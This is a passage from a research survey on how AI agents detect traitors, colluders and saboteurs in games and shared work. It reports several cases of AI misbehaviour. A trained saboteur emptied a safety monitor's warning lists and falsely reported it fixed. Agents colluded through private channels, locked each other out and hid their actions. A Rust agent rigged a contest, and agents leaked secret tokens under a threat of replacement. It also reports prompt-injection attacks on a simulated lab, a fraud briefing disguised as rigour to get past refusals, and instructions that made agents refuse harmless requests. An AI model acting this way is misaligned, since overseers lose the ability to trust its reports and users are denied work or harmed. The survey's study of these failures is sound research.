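The game Among Us gives a rough measure of how much lying hurts an honest team. A few Impostors secretly kill Crewmates, who try to finish their tasks and vote the Impostors out at meetings. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes games in which researchers adjusted the internal activity of two Llama 3.3 70B Impostors to make them more honest and left the Crewmates unchanged. The Crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to either 80% or 95%, depending on the method. A good lie detector would probably help the Crewmates less, because it would only show that an Impostor's alibi is false, while an honest Impostor may reveal where it was and what it did.

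Many deceptive statements aren't false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that Impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win.

Honest agents, however, sometimes say false things. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that try to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Its Among Us data has separate labels for which side a player is on and whether its statement is false. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers created all 1,616 examples of false Crewmate statements by instructing a model to say something untrue. In an ordinary game, then, a false statement nearly always comes from an Impostor, whereas in the settlement games described earlier, agents with aligned goals deceived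 each other too.

Win rates are a poor measure of detection because they also depend on the rules, such as the number of players. Before its main experiment, *Lies We Can See* (2026) varied that number, with GPT-4.1-mini on both sides. Two Impostors won all five games when they faced four Crewmates, four games when they faced five, and two when they faced six. Adding one or two Crewmates seems to have mattered a great deal, although five games per setting can't show exactly how much. Mirakhor (2026) instead stopped at fixed points during meetings to ask players what they believed, in more than 8,700 games with 21 model families. Their answers can help distinguish Impostors that fooled the Crewmates from those that won in some other way.

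Results for more recent models come from Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf but more complicated, in which every player has a unique role and dead players can keep talking. Clocktower Radio, a website that pits models against each other, has each pair play both sides. On its leaderboard in May 2026, Kimi K2.6 had won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro had won 88% on the good side and 58% on the evil side. MiMo may be better at finding traitors than at being one, while Kimi seems about equally good at both. But these figures come from only 34 and 26 matches, and winning on the good side also depends on persuading others to vote with you.

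Models seem to have difficulty finding traitors partly because they haven't been trained to do it. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes training small models to infer hidden roles from records of games. In Avalon, another game with hidden teams, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at identifying which side players were on rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, its score rose from 46% to 65%. Rewarding models only for winning did not reliably produce such gains, since a player can guess every role correctly and still lose.

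The trained model also made better use of evidence as it accumulated. The table shows how well it identified the Werewolves after each day of discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Evidence available | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model did slightly worse as it saw more of the game. If the same is true of larger models, a long record of its partners' behaviour may not help an agent that hasn't learned to interpret it. The agent also needs access to that record. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports that language models playing long sessions of poker developed sophisticated ideas of how their opponents played, but only if they had memory that lasted between hands. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones would lack this advantage.

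Detection is easier in all these games than in ordinary work. Players in Werewolf know that exactly two of the eight players are Werewolves, and identifying a Werewolf also reveals its goal. On the first day, after the first night's victim is gone, an honest player who accuses someone at random has a one in three chance of being right. Accusations are also a normal part of the game. A procurement agent doesn't know how many of its partners are defectors, if any, or what they might want, and an unfounded accusation could end a useful relationship. Werewolves must also kill to win, while a defector at work can do nothing suspicious for months.

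But games make detection harder in one way. Everyone expects lies, so one more liar attracts little attention, as may have happened with Fauchard and colleagues' malevolent players. A deliberate lie might stand out more in a team where agents normally tell the truth. The scout test is closer to ordinary work because the listener has no reason to expect a liar, but it doesn't test whether agents can identify others' goals.

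### Observers who see more than a teammate

An operator can often see what a teammate can't, such as every agent's choices, private messages and internal activity. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether observers should look for collusion in what agents say or in what they do. They gave groups of agents cooperative tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients.

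Their measure of actions is based on *regret*, the amount an agent could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's. Suppose two colluding agents could each have earned 1 more, while the outsiders could each have earned 4 more. The advantage is 3, so the coalition came closer to its own best result than the outsiders did. To measure what agents said, the researchers had a language model rate the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

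Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. Compared with runs without the channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the collusion rating rose by at least one point in only 2. When the pair was told to maximise its joint reward, each measure flagged 15 of the 19. The researchers conclude that unprompted agents collude in ways that their messages don't reveal.

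The evidence for this is weaker than the contrast between 11 and 2 suggests. The test of actions counts any increase, while the test of messages requires an increase of at least one point. If the private channel had no effect and the changes were random, 11 or more of the 19 models would show an increase about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more is only about 1%, so the result for the instructed pairs is much more convincing. A private channel also lets two honest agents coordinate better, which could give them an advantage without any harmful aim.

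Messages can also mislead in the opposite direction. The researchers found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but then often chose ordinary actions. Someone who read only the messages would accuse these agents of harm they hadn't caused, although their plans might still be worth knowing about.

The group's total result isn't a reliable guide either. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared resources. When the researchers told these coalitions to favour themselves but leave the total unchanged, the group did about as well as it did without collusion, with overall regret of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 when the coalitions tried to damage the group even at their own expense. An overseer who watched only the total might have caught the saboteurs but missed the agents that favoured themselves.

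A teammate couldn't easily calculate these measures, because they require a clear shared objective, everyone's rewards, and knowledge of what would have happened had agents chosen differently. Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the observer already knows who belongs to the coalition, and they infer collusion from behaviour rather than intent.

An observer with access to the agents' internal activity might be able to find the coalition itself. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, propose the following method:

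1. Record each agent's internal activity over many trials.
2. For each pair of agents, estimate the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one agent's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's.
3. Treat these values as the strengths of links in a network, and divide the network where the links are weakest relative to the size of the two parts.

For example, suppose four agents form two pairs, with mutual information of 0.5 within each pair and 0.1 between any two agents from different pairs. The six links add up to 1.4. Separating the two pairs cuts links totaling 0.4, or 29% of the total. Splitting both pairs would cut 1.2, or 86%, so the method separates the pairs and keeps each one intact.

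The method was tested on twelve small trained agents in three groups of four. When two agents swapped groups halfway through training, the average reward dipped and then recovered, but the method identified the new groups in all five runs. In another test, each agent learned separately to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule behaved alike 98% of the time, so a method based on behaviour wrongly grouped them into three coalitions. The analysis of internal activity correctly found no links between the agents.

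Berg and colleagues compared internal activity with the average reward, but a record of who chose what would probably also have revealed the swap, because the two agents had to start matching the choices of their new groups. Members of a group also received some of the same inputs, which can create mutual information even between agents that never influence each other. The researchers removed this problem in the imitation test by giving each agent separate inputs. When they used shared inputs in that test, three false groups appeared in the internal activity as well.

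The method also has not yet been applied to real groups of language-model agents. The researchers applied it to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, by treating the names of four people in a text as agents. When the text called Alice and Bob a team but described Alice working closely with Carol, the method grouped Alice with Bob. The same bias toward stated teams might help a hidden defector, which also has an official team. The method can't distinguish a harmful coalition from a useful one, and it can't find a defector that acts alone because there is no coalition to detect.

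### A blind audit of saboteurs

An overseer who can test an agent before deployment doesn't have to wait for it to do harm. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, then asked a human auditor to tell them apart from two benign versions. An automated auditing agent first ran each model through about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts. The human then had two hours to study the results.

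The auditor classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do only once in 32 attempts. It put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur stopped the crashes by emptying the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for, then reported that the service was fixed, and the report gave no sign of the sabotage.

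Working alone, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts but lost this evidence when it averaged scores and wrote overall summaries. All five models behaved somewhat erratically, so a few serious incidents did not stand out among many minor ones. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An agent that judges a partner by its average record could make the same mistake as the automated auditor.

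Auditors have an important advantage over teammates because they can test more situations, and more varied ones. If a saboteur does something obviously harmful in 1% of tasks, a teammate that shares 20 tasks with it has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An auditor who runs 700 independent tests has only about a one in 1,100 chance of missing every incident. This works only if the test scenarios are enough like the real tasks to trigger the sabotage.

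The audit was also easier than a search for hidden defectors would be. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to conceal what they did or to recognise tests, and the models sabotaged some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Some wrote about their goal of sabotage in their reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues call them "overt" for this reason. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models, which made the comparison harder. One benign model gave a clearly misleading report when acting as a monitor, which made the auditor more suspicious of it.

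### What an accusation is worth

Three of the five models in the audit were saboteurs. Among agents in ordinary use, defectors are probably much rarer, and this changes what an accusation means. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 agents are defectors, and that a detector flags 90% of defectors and 5% of honest agents:

| | Agents | Accused | Not accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Honest agents | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
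| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Of the 585 accused agents, 90 (about 15%) are guilty. If the same detector worked equally well in Werewolf, where a quarter of the players are Werewolves, about 86% of the accused would be guilty. So a detector that seems reliable in a game could be wrong about most of the agents it accuses in a marketplace.

Catching more defectors would barely raise the share of accused agents that are guilty. Even if the detector found all 100, that share would be only 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would instead raise it to about 65%. Checking everyone accused a second time could also help. If the second check were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag 81 defectors and about 25 honest agents, so 77% of those accused twice would be guilty. But nine more defectors would escape, and if both checks used copies of the same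 model, they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

The original detector may still be useful, depending on what its users do with an accusation. If they refuse to work with anyone it flags, they lose 5.5 honest partners for every defector they avoid, which is worthwhile only if a defector would harm the group more than 5.5 times as much as an honest partner helps it. Checking the 585 accused agents more closely does much less harm than excluding them, and would cover 90% of the defectors while leaving more than nine in ten agents alone.

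## Shared-work experiments with saboteurs and suspected saboteurs

An agent that refuses a colleague's odd request may stop an attack or delay the project for nothing. Hidden-role games provide little evidence of how often each happens, because the players' task is to find the traitor. Experiments in which agents have other work to finish come closer to measuring how much vigilance interferes with that work.

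### A chemistry lab under attack

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry lab staffed by seven agents. A manager assigns the work, a robot engineer controls the equipment, and five specialists do the rest. The agents can message each other and run code, and their job is to make certain porous materials crystallise better.

Once the agents have handled two messages, an attacker sends one of the specialists an instruction that would make the robot blow up the lab. The attacker never writes to the manager or the engineer, so the instruction normally has to pass between agents before it reaches the robot. The instruction may look like an emergency order or an urgent job for a client. Agents that fall for it rewrite it in their own words, so the engineer may receive what looks like a routine request from its manager.

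The researchers compared four defences, applying each to all seven agents. Two are safety instructions. The "passive" one tells agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the "active" one also tells them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two are "vaccines", false memories placed at the start of an agent's history. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembers refusing a malicious request. In the active one, it also remembers warning its colleagues. The memories concern unrelated attacks, such as a request to send the lab's microscope to some address.

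For each model and defence, the researchers ran 36 attacks and counted those that ended without an explosion. To measure the defences' side effects, they sent six unusual but harmless requests to each of 30 agents with realistic message histories, so any refusal was a mistake.

| Defence | Attacks without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
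| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

Both instructions and the active vaccine stopped about the same share of attacks, given standard errors of about 2 points. But agents with an instruction refused 39% to 48% of harmless requests, compared with about 13% for agents with a vaccine or no defence. The "tax" in the paper's title therefore applies to safety instructions, not to defences in general.

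The difference is clearest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Without a defence, it avoided an explosion in 81% of attacks and accepted 92% of harmless requests. With the active instruction, it avoided an explosion in 100% of attacks but accepted only 17% of harmless requests. The passive vaccine also raised avoidance to 100% but left acceptance at 92%, so the model became better at telling attacks from harmless requests. This may be because a remembered example shows what an attack looks like, whereas an agent told only to beware of suspicious messages may treat anything unfamiliar as suspicious. The experiment did not test this explanation.

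Vaccines did not work for every model. With GPT-4o mini, half the attacks succeeded both without a defence and with the passive vaccine, though only 14% succeeded with the active vaccine. GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to do worse with safety instructions. Its safe runs fell from 31 out of 36 to 24 with the active version of the instructions, though chance could just about explain the drop.

If no vaccine were available, whether the active instruction was worth using with the August GPT-4o would depend on how common attacks were and how much harm they did. The instruction prevents about 19 explosions per 100 attacks and adds 75 refusals per 100 odd requests. In a lab that receives 1,000 odd but harmless requests for every attack, it would cause about 3,900 extra refusals for each explosion it prevented. A lab would probably accept that many refusals to prevent an explosion, but not if the attack would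 only waste an afternoon.

The acceptance rates probably overstate the harm to routine work, because they were measured on odd requests, which a wary agent is most likely to refuse. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to follow such requests is only a stand-in for good collaboration. They did not measure whether the agents' wariness made the lab's research worse.

### Does the result still hold?

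The published tables cover five OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o. The paper mentions six models in its test of harmless requests, and its averages for that test differ slightly from those of the five listed models, probably because they include the sixth model. All the listed versions date from 2024, and there appears to be no direct replication with newer models. The attacks were also simple, as the researchers point out, and all aimed to cause the same explosion.

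It is also unclear how much the result depends on agents working in a group. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems in *SoK*, and they warn that a failure observed in a group is not evidence that interaction caused it. To establish that, researchers need to compare the group with a version in which the agents don't interact. The attack on the lab clearly depended on interaction, because the instruction had to pass between agents. But the refusals of harmless requests may not have, since each was one agent's reply to one message. Adding a general warning to a model's instructions may cause such refusals whether or not the model works in a team.

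### A hunt for Easter eggs

Unlike the lab agents, which could refuse a request but not remove a colleague, agents in the AI Village could vote a suspect out for the rest of the day. The Village brings together models from several companies, which have their own computers and share a group chat. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a project in which twelve of these agents built a role-playing game. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip an "Easter egg", any recognisable reference to an egg, into the game without the others noticing. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day to vote on suspects.

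Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, each on its second attempt. The other agents had written programs that searched new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 drew an egg-like shape instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. Claude Opus 4.5 was caught too, after trying to defend the addition of omelettes. GPT-5.1 planned to write the team's egg-scanning rules itself so that its egg would get through, but backed out.

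Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to sabotage the game, and Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day. Sonnet 4.6 gave ethical reasons, though Tekofsky thinks it mainly wanted to avoid being voted out of the project. When the dice chose them again, both complied. An agent's refusal to deceive was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would refuse the next time.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was not a saboteur, but it caused the most trouble for an honest agent, GPT-5. Technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the others wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the letters "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. Every other agent agreed, and they voted GPT-5 out, after which GPT-5 apologised.

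An agent that looks hard enough for such a pattern will usually find one, even in an innocent script. With a six-sided die, each colleague has a 17% chance of being a saboteur on a given day. If there are 200 ways to read letters into the blank spaces of a script, and each has a 1% chance of producing "EGG" by coincidence, 87% of innocent scripts will contain it. Even if every guilty script contains it too, finding it should raise the chance that the colleague is a saboteur from 17% to only 19%.

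The unanimous vote added little evidence against GPT-5, because the other agents seem to have relied on DeepSeek's discovery rather than their own. Yang and colleagues note that agreement among agents can make evidence look stronger than it is when the agents share models, context or sources. The team would have been less likely to remove GPT-5 if it had required at least two agents to find separate reasons for suspicion before a vote.

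The project's losses included GPT-5's work for the rest of that day and the time agents spent building and updating their scanners. Nobody ran the project without saboteurs for comparison, so the total loss is unknown. The dice gave the models unequal chances, and two of the strongest, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, never had to deceive anyone. Incompetence also made the suspects harder to judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported a die roll that had not happened, and Gemini 2.5 made mistakes when reviewing code. Tekofsky observes that such errors can look like sabotage to more competent agents.

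### A research team with a planted traitor

A saboteur may do better to defend its changes openly than to hide them. In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, the blogger computationalphilosopher had six copies of GPT-5.1-codex-mini carry out a scientific study. The agents had to simulate three families of random networks, measure the networks' properties and write a report that they believed would be part of a published paper. One agent was the coordinator and randomly assigned the other five to be an auditor, an analyst and three simulation leads.

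In six of the eleven runs, one agent, F, received a private briefing that described five distortions of the results as "non-negotiable scientific standards". These included removing outliers on one side only and replacing terms like "strong effect" with weaker ones. The experimenter disguised the fraud as rigour because the model had refused direct instructions to commit fraud. The briefing also told F to be suspicious of the other agents' motives, which helped to keep it harmful by giving it a reason to dismiss their correct objections.

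The distortions were plausible because each resembled good practice. One divided every measurement by log n, where n is the number of nodes. This is a reasonable way to compare the average distance between nodes in networks of different sizes, because in many random networks that distance grows roughly in proportion to log n. Other properties don't grow this way. For example, suppose 30% of the possible links between a node's neighbours exist, both in a network of 1,000 nodes and in one of 10,000. Dividing by the natural logarithm gives 0.043 and 0.033, a false drop of about a quarter.

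What the team could do about the sabotage depended on F's role:

- As a simulation lead, F corrupted the raw data, and the others could detect this by reading its code or checking the results independently. In one run, the coordinator demanded a correction six times, F refused, and the team submitted the study without F's part.
- As the analyst, F left the raw data alone and built the distortions into the analysis. When the auditor objected to an undocumented transformation, F documented it. The auditor then checked that the numbers were consistent and approved them.
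- As the auditor, F used its authority to change the code of all three simulations. The others undid the changes, F made them again, and the final data were F's version.

In another run, the coordinator wrote a program that automatically reversed F's changes. F responded with a program that reversed the coordinator's changes, and then F tried to alter the coordinator's program. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind swarm whose agents also tried to counter cheats but lacked the tools to stop them.

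Leaving out F's simulations was a form of withdrawal that removed up to a third of the study, but it was still better than publishing false results. In some runs, the coordinator instead replaced F's code and ran the simulation again, which protected the results without losing F's share of the work. This was possible only because another agent could do F's job.

The auditors mostly checked whether colleagues had followed and documented a procedure, and less often asked whether the procedure made scientific sense. The experimenter thinks this was probably due to the auditors' instructions. A stronger instruction to be suspicious might therefore have led them to demand more documentation, which F readily provided, without improving their judgement of the method. But eleven runs with one model and one task are not enough to establish this. The published account also doesn't report how auditors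 treated honest colleagues in the five runs without sabotage, so it gives no rate of false accusations.

### Believing the only agent that knows

The research team went wrong by accepting a well-presented error, but a group can also go wrong by disregarding a fact that only one member knows. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the information that all members share points to the wrong answer. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as which of two buildings to buy, and then voted. All four might know that building A is cheaper and closer than building B, while only one knows that the owner is about to demolish A. The group succeeds if most members vote for B.

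Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups of the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, depending on the model, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the decisions were not difficult.

These groups contained no saboteur, and their low scores may have causes other than distrust between agents. The agent with the decisive fact may have failed to mention it, or dropped it once the others seemed to agree. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in both ways. Counting how often an agent mentioned its fact, and how often the others then changed their minds, would show which problem was more common.

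A general warning about liars would not make agents share more information, and it could make others less willing to listen. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a colleague is a defector. Honest colleagues report a decisive private fact in 20% of decisions, while defectors invent one every time. The probability that such a claim is true is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.10), or 64%, so the listener should believe it. If a warning raises the initial suspicion to 20%, the probability falls to 44%, and a rational listener should side with the majority against every lone dissenter, including the honest ones.

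Mythos 5 also did best in the scout test described earlier, where a listener had to discount one lying source. A model can therefore resist a liar without becoming less willing to believe an honest dissenter, if it examines what each source could know and whether anything else supports the claim.

### Conflict without an enemy

The fight Anderson described, between Claude agents told to convert the same software to different programming languages, comes from a second experiment in the same August 2026 work. In each run, Anthropic used three copies of one model, none of which knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs with each model and observed each run for four hours.

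Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, blocked each other's access and sometimes disguised what they had done. None had a harmful objective, and each was only following its orders, but their retaliation gave the others real evidence of hostility. An agent whose work disappears may at first suspect an accident or a conflicting order. Once a colleague has locked it out, sabotage looks like the obvious explanation, and its response then looks like sabotage to the colleague.

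The models differed more in how they ended the conflict than in how they started it. The researchers distinguish three kinds of settlement: one agent forces the others out, all but one give up, or all of them agree on a truce.

| Model | How the conflict ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most runs that settled did so within two hours; some Mythos Preview runs went from force to a truce |
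| Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first won by force |

In successful truces, agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent. They removed their harmful code, apologised to one another in notes and asked a human to decide. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not always better at reaching a truce, because Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace.

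Mistrust caused only part of the conflict. The software could end up in only one language, so even agents that trusted each other completely could not all have done what their users asked. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that knew about the conflicting orders from the start, so it shows how agents interpret obstruction but not how much of the damage resulted from misplaced suspicion.

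A truce may not serve the people who gave the orders, either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust had reasoned privately about which measures would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other agents thought its proposal was fair, but it was using the proposal to win. This is milder than sabotage, but a hidden defector exploits the same kind of gap between what an agent appears to want and what it does want.

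Keeping agents apart would have prevented the fight, but it also has drawbacks. Anthropic also had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over twelve hours. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but completed few of the changes they proposed, because these often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed far more, mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. None of the agents had been told to expect a saboteur, so the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents were probably not protecting themselves. A measure of distrust based on how little agents touched each other's work would have suggested that they were.

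### Secrets for helpful strangers

In November 2026, TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reported a trial at the company AE Studio in which agents were far too trusting. Nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while holding a secret token, a kind of password for software, which they had explicit instructions not to share. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to get it they first had to hand over the token and run an installation script from strangers.

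Agents gave the token away in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary forums, the rates were 2% and 0%. Agents ran the script more often under pressure, at 34% when told that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, compared with 19% otherwise.

Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token told their users without being asked, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. For the script, agents volunteered the fact in 15 of 117 cases and admitted it when asked in 109. A user could therefore have discovered almost every breach by asking. This works because these agents had no hidden objective to protect, whereas a saboteur might well deny what it had done.

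These results are preliminary. They come from a news report about an internal hackathon, and some of the numbers are unclear. Fifteen percent of 181 trials is about 27, so the 43 handovers must include several agents from the same trial or some additional trials. It is also unclear from the report whether anyone on the ordinary forums asked for the token. If nobody did, the gap between 15% and 2% may show only that agents reveal more secrets when asked, not that they respond to pressure from a crowd of other agents.

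The differences between models are easier to believe. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. A model that leaked 15% of the time would do that in fewer than one in 3,000 sets of 50 trials. Most of the leaks came from cheaper models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. The 15% average therefore depends heavily on which models were tested, much as the average rate of cooperation in the Stag Hunt did.

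Other research also suggests that agents give in to social pressure. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found that privacy violations became more common when others questioned an agent over several turns instead of one. People can exploit the same weakness. Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* describes how researchers easily got agents to reveal private information by making them feel guilty, or at least act as if they did.

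### Why a general instruction to distrust others falls short

An agent told to be wary judges requests by how they look, but the harm depends on what they would do. For example, an agent might receive 100 odd but harmless requests and five malicious ones, one of which looks odd while the other four come with friendly offers of help. If the agent responded to a warning as the August 2024 GPT-4o did, it would refuse 83 of the harmless requests. It would probably refuse the odd malicious one too, but it might accept the four friendly ones. If a developer noticed these four and made the warning stronger, the agent would mainly refuse more of the harmless requests.

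Anthropic makes a similar point about its own experiments. Some agents trusted an unreliable source too much, and others trusted a single well-informed source too little, so raising or lowering trust in every source would fix one problem and worsen the other. People adjust their trust to the source. A court, for example, discounts testimony from witnesses who stand to gain, but it can still accept the word of a lone witness. An agent that did the same would have been warier of the strangers who wanted a token than of the colleague who knew that a building was due for demolition.

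It is hard to improve an agent's judgement with an instruction, so for some harms it is easier to take the decision away from the agent. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, recommends controlling where secret keys and other sensitive data are kept, because outsiders may be able to reach anything that a model can access. If the repair agents had been able to use the token only through a service that never revealed it, they could have talked freely to the strangers without giving it away. The research team had no such option, because someone still had to judge whether it made sense to divide a result by log n.

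## Agents trained by reinforcement learning to expect traitors

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn together, so each adapts to how the others behave during training. A program trained only with loyal partners has had no reason to learn to detect a traitor, and its response to one may be useless or harmful. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, describe such a failure in a battle from the video game StarCraft II. A traitor walked away from the fight and two teammates followed it, leaving the last one to face three enemies alone.

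### A running estimate of who is loyal

Li and colleagues trained agents to work out whom they could trust while they played. Their method turns the Bayesian game from the first section into a training routine:

1. At the start of each episode, the simulation gives every agent a hidden type, loyal or traitor, with no more than one traitor at a time.
2. A separate program controls the traitor and learns to make the team's reward as low as possible. It gets more practice than the loyal agents, so they train against something close to the worst case.
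3. Each loyal agent has a neural network that turns what the agent has seen so far into a probability that each teammate is the traitor. Bayes' rule would require knowing how the teammates choose their actions, so the researchers instead train the network on the true types, which the simulation knows.
4. The agent chooses its action using both its history and these probabilities.

Older methods often prepared for the worst case by treating every teammate as a potential enemy. One of the games that Li and colleagues used shows what this can cost. Two agents each choose between two actions for 100 rounds, and they score by choosing the same action in some rounds and different actions in others. Loyal partners that follow an agreed pattern can score every time. A traitor that knows the pattern can prevent every score, but an agent that chooses at random scores half the time whatever its partner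 does. If each success is worth 1, the averages are:

| Strategy | Loyal partner | Traitor | 10% chance of a traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the pattern | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Always choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Follow the pattern until the partner breaks it, then choose at random | 100 | 49.5 | 95 |

The last strategy works so well because the traitor can't do any harm without revealing itself. A traitor that mimicked a loyal partner would score points for the team. This makes the game an easier test for any method based on inference than many real tasks would be.

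The trained agents came close to the best possible score under attack in this game and in two harder ones, a food-gathering game and the StarCraft battle. They did about as well as agents that knew the true types. Li and colleagues also tested them with teammates that acted at random, teammates with distorted observations, and traitors trained against other methods. In the two simpler games, the trained agents' average reward across all the tests was about 6% higher than that of agents trained by other methods. In StarCraft, it was 25% higher.

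When there was no traitor, agents trained to expect one cooperated about as well as agents trained only with loyal partners. Preparing for traitors therefore led to little induced withdrawal, whereas the safety instructions in the chemistry lab made agents refuse many harmless requests.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the explicit probabilities. Agents without them trained against the same kind of traitor but sometimes misread it. In one StarCraft battle, the traitor advanced, two wounded teammates retreated as if help were coming, and the enemy killed another teammate. But in the underlying theory, agents in both versions can use their full history, so a network could learn to infer types without explicit probabilities. The probabilities may only make this easier to learn.

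### When to stop relying on a partner

An agent with a probability still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the supplier's agent sends the carrier's agent a loading plan. An honest plan saves 6 hours of work, a sabotaged one costs 24 hours, and ignoring the plan neither saves nor costs anything. If p is the probability that the supplier's agent is a traitor, and traitors always sabotage the plan, relying on it is worth

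6(1 − p) − 24p

hours on average. This is positive only if p is below 20%. In general, an agent that gains G from honest help and loses L from sabotage should stop relying on its partner once p exceeds G/(G + L).

The first section gave an example in which suspicion starts at 10% and rises to 18%, 31% and 47% after one, two and three wrong quotes in a row. With the same evidence, the carrier's agent should stop at very different points depending on the possible loss:

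| Loss from a sabotaged plan | Stop relying above | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | After four wrong quotes in a row |
| 24 hours | 20% | After two |
| 114 hours | 5% | Before the first quote |

A traitor that sabotages only some of its plans is worth tolerating for longer. If it spoils one plan in four and the other three are as good as an honest agent's, the average loss from a known traitor's plan is only 1.5 hours. With a possible loss of 24 hours, the limit rises from 20% to 80%.

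The agent may also be able to check the plan. Suppose a check takes 1 hour and always finds sabotage. Checking then gains 5 hours with an honest partner and loses 1 hour with a traitor. The carrier's agent should use the plan unchecked if p is below about 4%, check it if p is between 4% and 83%, and ignore it if p is higher. A quick check thus preserves most of the gain from cooperation over a wide range of p and makes a precise estimate of p much less important.

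### Partners with uncertain loyalties

The loyal agents in these experiments shared a single reward, so they already had an incentive to cooperate. Agents working for different firms may not have that incentive, and selfish agents trained by reinforcement learning usually learn to defect against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) reports a different result when agents were unsure how much their partners valued their rewards.

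At the start of each training episode, the simulation sorted the agents into random groups, some with only one member. Within a group, each agent's reward was a random mixture of its own payoff and the payoffs of the others. Agents saw the proportions of these mixtures with random errors, and some saw them more accurately than others.

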